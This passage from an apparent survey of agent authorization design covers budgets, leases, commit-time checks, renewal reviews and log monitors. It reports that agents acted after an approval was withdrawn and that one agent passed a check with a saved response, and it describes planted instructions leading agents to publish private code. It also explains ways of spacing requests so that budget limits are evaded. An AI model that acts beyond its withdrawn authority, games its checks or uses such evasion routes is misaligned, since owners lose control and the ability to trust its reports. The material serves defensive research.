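Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a short simulation. They chose parameters that make the model's behaviour visible, so the simulation is not an empirical result, and they report no trial with a real agent.

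The user in the example maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read the public issues, which count as untrusted input, so s starts at 1.5. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, λ is 0.25, and T is 30 minutes.

At minute 40, the agent has to fix a failing build in the user's public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together would use 12, because writing to a public repository adds an outside channel and raises s to 3. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, asks for write access at minute 46, which brings the rate to 14, and returns both permissions at minute 52. The repair uses 93 units. If the agent had taken both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

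About two thirds of the saving comes from returning the permissions promptly. At the same rates, an agent that took both at the start but returned them at minute 52 would use 144 units of budget. A budget of 600 easily covers any of these plans, so nothing forces the agent to choose the one that uses the least. The design shows the agent in advance how much each option would use, but Parkinson and colleagues do not know whether real agents would respond to this information. They propose a study comparing agents that only see these amounts with agents that also have an enforced budget.

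The attack begins at minute 90, when the agent starts to summarise the issues in the other public repository. One issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent asks for read access to a new private repository every minute. Private code is sensitive data, so s rises to 3, and the repeated requests raise h from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth. The cost rate rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

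By the paper's equations, the budget still holds about 450 units at minute 100. A ninth repository would raise the rate to about 59 units a minute, and ten minutes at that rate would use nearly 590 units, more than remains, so the issuer passes the request to the owner. The issuer combines it with the next 21 requests, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories in the middle of a routine summary. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

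By then the agent had had access to each private repository for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is probably enough to read much of the code. The ceiling, not the budget, kept that code private. The issuer refused the agent's attempts to open a pull request on the public repository at minutes 96 and 125. At the second attempt the agent no longer had access to the private repositories, but the session still counted as having sensitive data.

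### Permissions that never use up the budget

The first private repository used 3.5 units a minute, less than the refill rate of 5, so the budget would have stayed full if the agent had stopped there. Any set of permissions that uses units more slowly than the refill rate also leaves the budget full, so only the leases limit those permissions.

These leases are weak limits, because the agent can request the same permission again and the issuer grants any request within the agent's budget without anyone's approval. An agent that renewed its access to one private repository every hour would use about 3.25 units of its budget a minute and could keep that access indefinitely.

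An agent can also avoid most of the extra charge for repetition by spacing out its requests. Suppose it asks for a different private repository every ten minutes and returns each one after a minute. By the paper's equations, each repository uses about six units, and 50 flow in before the next request. In eight hours the agent could read from all 48 repositories with its budget almost full, and the owner would never receive a request. The ceiling would still prevent the agent from publishing the code.

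A refill rate below 3 units a minute would prevent the agent from holding a private repository forever, but the ten-minute pattern would still work because it needs only 0.6. A separate limit on the number of private repositories in any 24 hours would stop that pattern, as would a lease that only a person can renew. Parkinson and colleagues' design does include a slower audit, which looks for permissions the agent has leased in many recent tasks. But the audit presents these to the owner as candidates for the free baseline, and it would not pick out 48 repositories that the agent had used once each.

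### A payment consent with a cap, a budget and an end date

British banks already operate a similar permission for payments. A variable recurring payment is one of a series that a payment firm takes from a customer's account under a single long-lasting consent. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), part of the standard that banks and payment firms follow, requires the customer to approve the consent at their bank. The firm can then vary the dates and amounts without asking again, as long as every payment meets the terms of the consent.

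Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* lists the fields. The two amounts below are examples from Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, and the payee and dates are hypothetical.

| Field | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CreditorAccount | who receives the money | the customer's savings account |
| MaximumIndividualAmount | the most in one payment | £100 |
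| PeriodicLimits: Amount | the most in one period | £1,000 |
| PeriodicLimits: PeriodType | day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year | month |
| PeriodicLimits: PeriodAlignment | whether periods follow the calendar or start on the date of the consent | calendar |
| ValidFromDateTime | the start (optional) | 1 October 2026 |
| ValidToDateTime | the end (optional) | 31 March 2027 |

The payment firm must stay within these limits, but the bank also checks each payment and must reject any that would exceed them. The firm therefore does not control the count, just as an agent does not control the count kept by its enforcement point. One consent can contain up to six periodic limits, one for each period length, so a customer can combine a daily cap against bursts with a yearly cap against slow losses. Payments the bank rejects do not count towards the limits, and refunds do not restore any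 allowance.

The periods are fixed windows, so a firm could take £1,000 in ten payments on 31 October and another £1,000 in ten payments on 1 November. The rules reduce the allowance only in the first period, and only if that period follows the calendar. For example, a consent that starts on 6 June with a limit of £300 per calendar month allows £250 for the rest of June.

This system requires a budget but not a lease. If the customer leaves the end date blank, the consent never expires, even after 13 months without a payment. The customer can revoke it at any time, but no rule requires a regular review.

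These consents are widely used. Open Banking Limited reports that variable recurring payments make up 16% of open-banking transactions, and that "sweeping" payments, which move money between a customer's own accounts, nearly doubled in 2025. An open-ended consent is easier to accept for sweeping because the money stays in the customer's name even if a firm moves too much. An agent's owner has no such protection after a mistaken deletion or a message to the wrong supplier, and so has more reason to insist on an end date.

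## Enforcing the limit across credentials, sub-agents and retries

An authority budget works only if the enforcement point reserves the budget each action needs before the action runs, and if every copy of the agent draws on the same budget. Banks and databases have used this method for decades. Agents make it harder because they start sub-agents, retry calls that seem to have failed, and act on approvals they read some time earlier. Each of these behaviours can produce two effects when the owner allowed only one, even if every individual check was correct.

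### One purchase, from request to bill

Suppose the maintenance agent needs a test server for a day and asks to rent one for at most $60. Its budget for cloud operations is five points in any 24 hours, and every $20 of spending uses one point. It has already used one point today by stopping a server.

The enforcement point first identifies the calling agent and its task from the credential, because the model may have written anything in the request itself. It then checks the ceiling, which rules out production systems but not test servers. Next it reads the balance and reserves three points, the most the rental could cost, before passing the call to the cloud provider. The provider bills $40, so the enforcement point settles two points and releases the third.

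| Stage | Settled | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| After reserving for a $60 rental | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After settling the $40 bill | 3 | 0 | 2 |

No other request may come between reading the balance and reserving the points. If two calls for three points each read the balance of four before either reserved anything, both would go ahead and the agent would spend six points. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), a proposed set of messages for such decisions, requires the reading and reserving to be one indivisible step. When an action draws on several budgets, the software must check them all before it reserves from any. It must also write the reservation to permanent storage before the action starts, so that a crash leaves a record of the unfinished action.

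Deducting the price afterwards would come too late, as it did for the circuit breaker in Mohammadi's simulation.

The model also could not keep the balance in its context, because software shortens the context during a long job, a restart may erase it, and two sub-agents working in parallel have no access to each other's context.

With a rolling window, the 24 hours should run from settlement, not reservation. If the provider took an hour to deliver the server, an entry dated from the reservation would drop out of the log 23 hours after the server appeared, and the agent could then exceed five points in a day.

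Saha recommends attaching a deadline to every permission that reserves budget, in case no report of the outcome arrives. When the deadline passes without a report, the software logs the expiry and releases the points. Otherwise unused permissions would tie up the budget and block legitimate work. But the action may have happened even if no report arrived. If the server may already exist, it is safer to treat the points as spent until the provider confirms that it did not rent one out.

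The accounts may also be unreachable, for example during a network fault. In that case, the protocol recommends that agents perform no governed actions. An owner can choose to let agents continue to perform harmless actions from a stored list, but the list may not include any action that needs a budget.

### One account for all the sub-agents

Suppose the engineer allows one server purchase, and the agent splits the job between two sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets its own copy of the allowance, each can buy a server and still pass its check, because it has bought only one.

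An agent that delegates therefore has to transfer or share its allowance rather than copy it. If it transfers its one purchase to the first sub-agent, its balance falls to zero and it has nothing to give the second. If both sub-agents instead draw on the parent's account, the first to reserve the purchase gets the server.

Mohammadi's proposed irreversibility budget for fleets of agents applies the shared-account approach at three levels: the agent, its workflow, and the tenant (the customer who owns them all). An action goes ahead only if its charge fits the balance at every level, and the ledger reserves the charge at all three in one step. The lower limits can add up to more than the tenant's limit because the tenant's limit still applies.

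The lower limits protect agents from each other. In one simulation, a rogue workflow used so much of a shared budget that a neighbouring workflow got only 48% of its work through. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised that to 89%.

A large service may run several copies of its accounting software, and these must agree on how many points remain. Otherwise, two copies could each reserve the last point and together exceed the limit, just as uncoordinated sub-agents could. Synchronising the copies takes time, and agents may have to wait when the copies can't reach each other.

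### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Mohammadi simulates fifty purchasing agents that share a price alert. The agents are simple random processes, not language models. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the tenant tolerates a loss of $250,000 in a trading day.

The budget charges each purchase for its residual loss, meaning what the tenant would still lose after cancellations and refunds. Because nobody knows that amount in advance, the charge is a high estimate which the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time:

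charge = 95th percentile of (value × share not recovered) = 0.52 × value

In the simulation, the tenant recovers 75% of a purchase on average, so it loses an average of $3,750 on a typical $15,000 order, but the order's charge against the budget is $7,800. Sharing one budget matters because splitting $250,000 equally would give each agent $5,000, which is too little to cover the charge for one typical order.

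When only individual agents had limits, losses exceeded the tenant's tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. Losses with ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but they rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times, about $12 million, with a thousand, although every order was within its agent's limits.

The shared budget kept losses to about 48% of the limit at every fleet size. This follows from the prices, at which a full budget covers about $481,000 of purchases. The tenant loses a quarter of that on average, or about $120,000.

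A flat cap on the face value of purchases also protects the tenant, but it treats refundable and final orders alike. On a mix of the two, the priced budget let through 1.8 times as much value as the flat cap and 1.7 times as much as the best of the other pooled caps. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times when the types of purchase were more alike, so pricing helps mainly where actions differ widely in how well the owner can undo them.

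The budget mostly held back the rush of purchases that followed the alert. All ordinary purchases before the alert went through, but only 14% of those it triggered did. Once the budget had run out, later purchases had to wait for the next window. Letting a separate authority approve up to 50 more purchases per window raised the share of these later purchases that went through to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. The approvals were recorded in a separate account, which left the ordinary limit unchanged and showed who had accepted the extra risk.

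Enforcing the limit depends on correct charges. When charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of simulated runs, and the ledger did not show it. When charges were four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed value went through, which an owner would notice at once. Charging too much is therefore better than charging too little. The type of each purchase also has to come from a trusted record. When the simulation let colluding agents label final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

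The charges also depend on losses being independent, which is the weakest part of the design. Fifty agents that buy the same goods on the same alert may all have trouble cancelling at once. When the alert lowered average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges as soon as the rush began would have solved this, but a delay of five time steps in a 50-step rush still left 39% of runs over the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than leaving the charges unchanged.

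Mohammadi suggests declaring in advance which actions share a trigger, so that each one makes the next use more of the budget, but has not tested this. Counting each action at full face value from the start would be safe but would turn the scheme back into the flat cap.

Some evidence suggests that agents act alike. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of language-model agents. When agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. This supports the idea that one message can trigger the same action across a whole fleet, but it doesn't show that losses also become harder to recover, which the simulation assumes. The prices were also invented, and the tests included no refunds.

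### When the reply gets lost

Suppose the cloud provider rents out the server but its reply never arrives. The agent's request times out, so it sends the request again. The enforcement point may count one server twice against the budget, or the provider may rent out a second one.

Single-use tokens do not prevent a retry from using the same permission twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent submits the request again. The issuer finds that the first token is spent and creates a new one, and $500 leaves the account a second time even though each token was used only once.

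Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials, when the outcome is uncertain. They ran models from three families on 282 such actions, and in 10,152 runs the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. The researchers caused the uncertainty deliberately, so these rates don't show how often it occurs in real use.

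Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the permission itself. The record holds the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. The database accepts only one record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a repeated request finds the existing record and gains no new allowance. Each permitted use then passes through three states:

1. *Issued*: the use is available.
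2. *Prepared*: one request has claimed it and received a fixed key, and no other request can claim it.
3. *Committed*: the receiving service has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the software crashes after the second step, it resumes with the same key. An idempotent service that has already seen the key returns its earlier answer without acting again. The same record covers sub-agents, because creating one uses or reserves part of the parent's allowance.

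Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with an equally thorough ledger on a server that sent the agent only a reference number. Both blocked all 4,036 repeats, whereas the ordinary single-use scheme issued a new token for each one. The protection therefore comes from the permanent record, and an owner doesn't need a special kind of token. They also killed and restarted the software on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure, and found no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service recognised the key. The extra steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

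The system also has to recognise when two differently worded calls mean the same thing. In a test on new examples, rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. Wrong tool descriptions do far more damage. When the researchers labelled state-changing actions as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

If the receiving service does not recognise keys, no ledger can guarantee that an action takes effect only once. CapLease still limits how often it starts the action, but a crash at the wrong moment can make the action take effect twice, as happened in a control test. Saha forbids a retry in this situation unless somebody can establish that the first attempt had no effect. The software reports the outcome as unknown and leaves the receiving system or an operator to resolve it.

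CapLease was built for actions that a user confirms one at a time, but a rolling budget is meant to make those confirmations unnecessary. The maintenance agent might rent two identical servers on purpose, and without a confirmation for each, the second rental looks the same as a retry in the record. The calling software therefore has to give each intended action its own number and reuse that number for every retry. Saha's protocol does this, and when a number is repeated, it returns the original decision without reserving the budget again. If the model proposes the same rental again as a new action, the request gets a new number and is charged to the budget a second time, so the budget still limits how many servers the agent can rent by mistake.

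### An approval that ended too early

A permission can be valid when the enforcement point checks it but invalid by the time the action takes effect. For example, an engineer might withdraw an approval while the agent's request is waiting in a queue. A check of only the server and the request would still pass, because neither has changed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies seventeen published and repaired security flaws in three agent products where an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other twelve, the product did more than the user had approved even though nothing had changed. Thirteen of the seventeen flaws concern a single product, so the set doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

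The remedy, commit-time authorisation, moves the decisive check to the service that carries out the change. In the same indivisible step as the change, the service confirms that:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts it relied on still hold;
- any earlier steps it depended on have finished;
- the request matches exactly what somebody approved;
- nobody has cancelled this line of work.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second approval, given for that version, is later withdrawn. If a service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether anyone approved the current version, both checks pass, even though no valid approval covers the change.

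Agents do not reliably notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 office and software tasks under a rule that they could act only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, somebody withdrew the approval or changed a fact it relied on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows unauthorised completions in 36 runs each, except for Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests.

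| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column partly reflects the set-up, since in some tasks the agent had no access to anything that would have revealed the change. Even so, the results show that telling an agent about a withdrawal works much better than expecting it to check for one. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool regularly.

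The check at the receiving service stopped every unauthorised effect, but this result was guaranteed because the researcher judged the results by the same rule that the service applied. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In a set of coding tasks, agents lost permission to publish to the live system without notice. When the service checked only the version of the code, three models published to the live system anyway in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, none of them did. In 11 runs the agent instead published to a rehearsal system, for which it had separate permission and instructions, so a refusal at the last moment does not have to end the job if the owner has provided a permitted alternative.

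The check can also be too strict. In another test, an approval applied to a whole ticket, so the service refused three or four writes per model after a change to a field the agent had never read. Owners should tie each approval only to the facts it depends on.

### How long a withdrawal takes

The check is simplest when one service keeps both the approval and the thing to be changed. Often these belong to different companies. The approval service can then issue a reservation for one exact action, which works once and soon expires. The receiving service uses it up as it makes the change. But the reservation remains valid if the owner withdraws the approval in the meantime. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on this delay:

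longest delay = lifetime of the reservation + 2 × largest clock error

With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, an action could happen up to twelve seconds after the reservation was issued. Only actions that already hold a reservation can happen this late, and each already counts against the budget. A general credential that lasts an hour is much worse, because any number of new actions can start before it expires.

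Shorter reservations reduce the delay but waste work. In a test with sixteen workers sharing one program, almost no writes finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, because the program typically took 342 milliseconds to use one. With one-second reservations, nearly 99% finished. When all sixteen workers tried to change the same item, only one succeeded however long the reservation lasted, because the first change made the other fifteen attempts out of date. Withdrawals during a reservation were tested only on a simulated clock.

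### Effects that outlast the grant

Ending a grant stops new calls but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a sub-agent that continues after its parent has changed plan, a queued message whose recipient is no longer correct, and a stored copy of data that survives the loss of access to the original. Scheduled jobs and newly created credentials can also outlast the grant. If the maintenance agent sets up a nightly clean-up, that job could keep deleting files long after the two weeks are over.

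The design therefore has to meet several requirements, none of which has been tested in published work. The enforcement point should record every sub-agent, scheduled job and credential under the grant that produced it, and each should end no later than that grant does. A scheduled job should need permission and draw on the budget each time it runs, because a single deduction when the job is created would cover only the first night. Rented servers need an end date or a reservation for their full cost. The engineer has already placed the agent's own permissions under the ceiling, which also covers creating new credentials.

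When several owners share a sub-agent, ending one grant should not cut off the others. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who delegated to whom and keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent line of permission remains. A budget for such an agent also has to record which owner each action was for.

The counts so far include only calls that pass through the enforcement point. An owner must block any other route to a protected service, most directly by keeping the service's password or key with the enforcement point so that the agent never holds it. The enforcement point must also be trustworthy. Saha's protocol assumes that the software carrying out a call performs exactly the action it received permission for, and offers no protection if it does not.

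### Draft standards and current products

Two proposals would let different companies' software share these checks. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. No working group has endorsed either, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it.

The more complete one for budgets is the Agent Action Decision Protocol, which Saha revised in September 2026 and which expires on 5 March 2027. It covers the sequence of deciding, reserving, acting and reporting. It is stricter than the budgets described so far because irreversible actions always need a person's approval, so the engineer would have to approve each permanent deletion even when the agent had five points left.

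*The Delegation HTTP Authentication Scheme for Request-Bound Authority* (McGraw, 2026) would let a service outside the owner's control respond to an agent's request by demanding proof of its authority. The agent would present a signed statement, issued on the owner's behalf, that names the agent, an amount and an expiry date. It would then receive a short-lived credential for that one request, valid for 120 seconds in the draft's example. The July 2026 version of the draft expires on 24 January 2027. The draft does not cover how the issuer decides whether to sign, so the owner still needs a ledger to keep the total.

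Existing systems fall short of this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, most of them research proposals. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those only between sessions, which is little help with an agent that runs for two weeks without a break. Twelve enforced their rules by fixed code or by asking the user, without relying on a language model's judgement. None had a mathematical proof that its enforcement code was correct.

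The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They could observe only what a user sees, and the products may have changed since. Most let users revise permissions, but they tended to offer either constant approval requests or an automatic reviewer that users had little control over. In Claude's chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions still had it. The only remedies the researchers found were using the operating system's own controls or removing the program.

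## What happens when authority expires

If a lease expires in the middle of a job, the agent may leave behind a problem worse than an unfinished task. Renewal therefore has to begin while the agent can still finish or reverse what it is doing. The example below uses hypothetical times and quantities to follow one renewal for the maintenance agent.

### One renewal

The agent began work at noon on a Monday under consecutive three-day leases, so its third lease ends at noon on Wednesday of the following week.

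1. At noon on Tuesday, the enforcement point tells the engineer and her deputy that the lease has 24 hours left. It also puts a notice in the agent's context, because agents in Santos-Grueiro's tests responded far better to a notice than to a status tool they had to consult.
2. From 9:00 on Wednesday, the enforcement point refuses to start any job that might run past noon.
3. At 11:00, the software saves the state of the work, limits the agent to reading, and sends the engineer a review sheet. The agent can then change nothing while she reads.
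4. By noon, the engineer renews, narrows, widens or ends each part of the grant. If she doesn't answer, a default takes effect.

The saved state lists finished and unfinished tasks, open budget reservations, and every call whose outcome is unknown. Those calls keep their original numbers in case the agent has to retry them. The log of recent use carries over into the new lease.

The agent's own notes need more care. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) warn that text from a web page or a tool can end up in an agent's memory and influence its later actions. A malicious instruction saved this way could survive a renewal even if the agent restarts with an empty context. It is safer to save facts in fixed fields, copied from the enforcement point's log where possible, and to treat any free text as untrusted.

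### Stopping halfway

Suppose the enforcement point had no rule about long jobs. At 10:00 the agent starts moving the shared test database to a cheaper server. It stops the old server so that no data changes during the copy, and rents a new one for $40. At noon, with half the data copied, the agent's credentials expire. Neither server works, colleagues' tests fail, and the provider keeps billing for the new server.

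Running out of budget can do the same damage. Stopping the old server uses one point and renting the new one uses two. An agent that started with three points would have none left to stop the new server if the copy failed.

One remedy is to treat the move as a single job. Before it starts, the agent registers the steps, the longest time they could take and how to reverse them. The enforcement point accepts the job only if it fits within the lease, and reserves four budget points, including one for stopping the new server. If the copy still overruns, a closing permission remains valid for a few minutes after the lease expires, but only for restarting the old server and stopping the new one.

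A closing permission is an exception to the usual rule that an expired grant allows nothing. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, recommends denying an action whenever the system cannot confirm that someone has authorised it. It accepts exceptions for emergencies, safety-critical systems and cases where stopping is worse than continuing, but requires designers to justify each one explicitly. Designers can meet that condition by registering the job in advance, but not by letting the agent declare, when its authority expires, that it is too busy to stop.

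### What the reviewer sees

The engineer has not watched the agent for three days, so she can judge only what the review sheet contains.

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest 24 hours | reading 1,310 of 2,000 points; code 7 of 20; messages 10 of 12; cloud 1 of 5 | enforcement point |
| Notable actions | two messages to one supplier; four refused attempts to edit payment code | enforcement point |
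| Lasting effects | one "test" server stopped on Tuesday; the sales team had used it on Monday | cloud provider |
| Change of plan | the agent wants to move the test database, which nobody requested | comparison with the last approved task list |
| Authority requested | the same budgets, plus nine cloud points in one day to move the database and delete the old server | agent |

The provider's record shows that the agent used only one cloud point, but used it on the server with the customer demonstration. The budget figures alone would look reassuring because they show only the small total. The engineer restarts the server and puts it under the ceiling. She also recognises the supplier she had told the agent to leave alone and removes it from the list of permitted recipients, so her instruction is now held in the enforcement point, where the agent can't lose it.

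She renews the code budget and refuses the extra cloud points. The move itself needs only four, and the agent can ask to delete the old server another day. If the library updates were finished, she could end the agent's permission to change code and renew the rest.

The sheet should also include the agent's explanation, since a log doesn't show why the agent tried to edit payment code. The explanation should appear separately, under the agent's name. A summary written by the agent omits anything the agent overlooked, and may omit more if a hostile instruction has influenced the agent.

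*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that provides a stronger form of log. For each proposed action, AgentBound produces a receipt with the action, the delegation, the exact version of the owner's rules and the decision. The agent signs the receipt, and then the governance service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature, so any later alteration is detectable. An auditor with the same rules can repeat the decision and check that the result matches. AgentBound writes the receipt before the action runs, so the reviewer still needs the cloud provider's records to learn what happened.

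### Software that searches the record

A three-day log may contain thousands of entries, and an important decision may be spread over several of them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can find the decisions a user should check. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, uses ordinary software to join each request to the action and response that followed, group these by task, and keep a link to the original entry. A second model, the monitor, then reads the organised record.

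One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection. Eight models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when given the raw record, and all eight improved with the organised record, to between 37% and 61%. Long records were harder, and in the longest third of sessions, three of the models averaged 42% with the raw record and 53% with the organised one.

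Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without.

| Monitor | Found, raw record | Found, organised record | False alarms, raw record | False alarms, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Luna found nearly all of the decisions, but only because it flagged nearly every entry. GLM-5.3 raised few false alarms but missed almost half of the decisions. Either could point a reviewer to entries she might have skipped, but "nothing found" from such a monitor is a weak reason to renew an agent's authority.

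The researchers then built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A review of results is due after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, and users can change both thresholds. The software checks them only when the agent is about to end its response, so an agent that works for eight hours without a break gets no such review until the end. The agent also reviews its own work, whereas a lease needs a timer outside the agent and somebody else to decide whether to renew it.

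Codex ran five research tasks twice each, once with the review and once without. In each task, it disclosed the main problem only in the run with the review. In one, a check of an outside service had passed by using a saved response instead of contacting the service. Five pairs of runs are too few to estimate how often the review would help, but they illustrate why a reviewer should not rely on an agent's unprompted report.

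### If nobody answers

The maintenance agent's second lease ended at noon on a Sunday. If the engineer had not replied until 9:00 on Monday, the agent would have been under the default for 21 hours.

| Default | What the agent can do meanwhile | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | nothing beyond a closing permission | urgent work waits |
| Reading only | read within its budget and draft changes | it can still collect private data |
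| Short extension | everything the old grant allowed | mistakes continue unreviewed |

An extension until Monday morning would have let the agent use up to five more cloud points, enough to permanently delete one server, and send up to four messages to suppliers. Read-only access would have allowed neither. But read-only access is safe only if the agent cannot send data out, and even a request for a web page can carry private text in its URL.

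The default can therefore differ by category. The maintenance agent could keep reading code and preparing changes in its sandbox, while outgoing messages and cloud operations stop. An extension makes sense for work such as restarting a failed service, where stopping would cause more harm than another few hours of mistakes. It should happen only once and keep the old budget, because an extension that renews automatically gives the agent authority that never expires.

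Silence may also mean that the engineer is ill or has left the company. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a delegation can still approve, redirect or withdraw it. They find no such signal in current authorisation standards. An owner who cannot answer also cannot withdraw an extension, so the case for granting one weakens as the silence continues. Naming a deputy addresses this better than granting a longer extension.

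### Four reasons to review a grant

The simplest reason for authority to expire is that a set time has passed. An expiry date takes effect without anyone having to detect a change, so it also covers changes that nobody noticed, such as the sales team's use of the test server. The interval between expiry dates is calculated separately.

An agent that exhausts its budget usually only has to pause until the rolling window refills it. The engineer needs to make a decision only if the agent asks for more points. The engineer should still review an agent that runs out every day, because either the budget is too small or the work has changed. Granting extra points should not extend the lease, because the agent could then postpone its review by spending quickly.

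A grant should end when its task is complete, even if the lease has days left. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for actions taken under a valid credential after its purpose has ended. In their view, a grant should end when its justification does, and an expiry date merely limits the damage if nobody notices that it has. It is safe to accept the maintenance agent's report that it has finished, since a false report would only lose it permissions. But a claim that it still has work to do should not extend the grant past its expiry date.

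The fourth reason is that the agent may change. The engineer approved a particular model with particular instructions and tools, but the agent's credential will still work even if any of these are replaced.

### Authority earned under a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang propose a lease for agents that change, measured in protected actions, which are actions whose effects the enforcement point controls. A lease of 50 protected actions ends after the fiftieth, whether that takes an hour or a month. The grant also contains a measurement of the agent when the owner approved it, a list of the kinds of change the agent may undergo without ending the grant, and a ceiling.

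A limit on the number of actions alone works better for a busy agent than for an idle one. An agent that used five of its 50 actions and then waited three months could still take the other 45, even though the company had changed. A long-running agent therefore also needs a deadline, which the model allows.

When the agent changes in a way not on the list, the enforcement point suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within the ceiling. The paper describes six kinds of change.

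| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control | a new model, instruction or stored memory | measure the agent again |
| Capability | a new tool, credential or network connection | recalculate its permissions |
| Delegation | a new sub-agent | give it less authority, for its subtask only |
| Phase | from testing to deployment | require permission for the new phase |
| Source of trust | text from an email becomes a lasting instruction | trace the text and review high-impact actions |
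| Enforcement | a weaker sandbox or approval rule | stop until someone outside the agent's control approves |

A change of phase is the easiest change to miss, because the agent's model, tools and memory can all stay the same. For example, when an agent moves from testing code to publishing it, its actions start to affect customers instead of a sandbox.

Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can grow as it proves reliable. The software may propose more authority on the basis of passed tests or a low error rate, but it always applies one limit:

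active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both sets. The software can reduce authority at any time, but only a new decision by the owner can raise the ceiling.

This "earned authority" is a poor guide to what a hostile agent could do. If twenty harmless server stops earned the maintenance agent the right to delete, an attacker controlling it could have it stop twenty servers and then delete one. Zhang and Zhang prove that when an agent can produce all the necessary evidence itself, their analysis guarantees no limit tighter than the ceiling. The engineer should therefore set a ceiling she could tolerate on the first day. A lower guaranteed limit requires evidence the agent can't produce itself, such as a colleague's signature or an outside audit.

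Earned authority also tends to accumulate, because a good record does not disappear. The paper suggests dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the authority the agent usually holds, but it leaves the worst case unchanged because the agent can earn the permission back in the same way.

The scheme works only if the enforcement point detects changes to the agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's software loads a new network tool without reporting it to the enforcement point. The agent then runs its tests and sends the output to an outside server. The enforcement point approves this every time because running tests is permitted. Comparing an exact fingerprint of the agent before each action would catch any change to what the fingerprint covers, but it would also suspend an agent for saving a harmless note. A provider may also update a model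 without announcing it. The lease's expiry date is the fallback for changes that go undetected.

Zhang and Zhang have not tested the scheme. They propose an experiment that would deliberately change agents and measure how often old grants remain in force, how often unauthorised effects follow, how many harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users must decide again.

### When the evidence no longer applies

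*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), by Shajari, makes an agent's authority depend on the evidence supporting it. A test report on an old model can be authentic and in date but not apply to the model that replaced it. The system therefore checks whether each piece of evidence is valid and, separately, whether it applies to the current agent and conditions. The owner's policy converts the evidence that passes both checks into permissions, up to a limit the owner sets.

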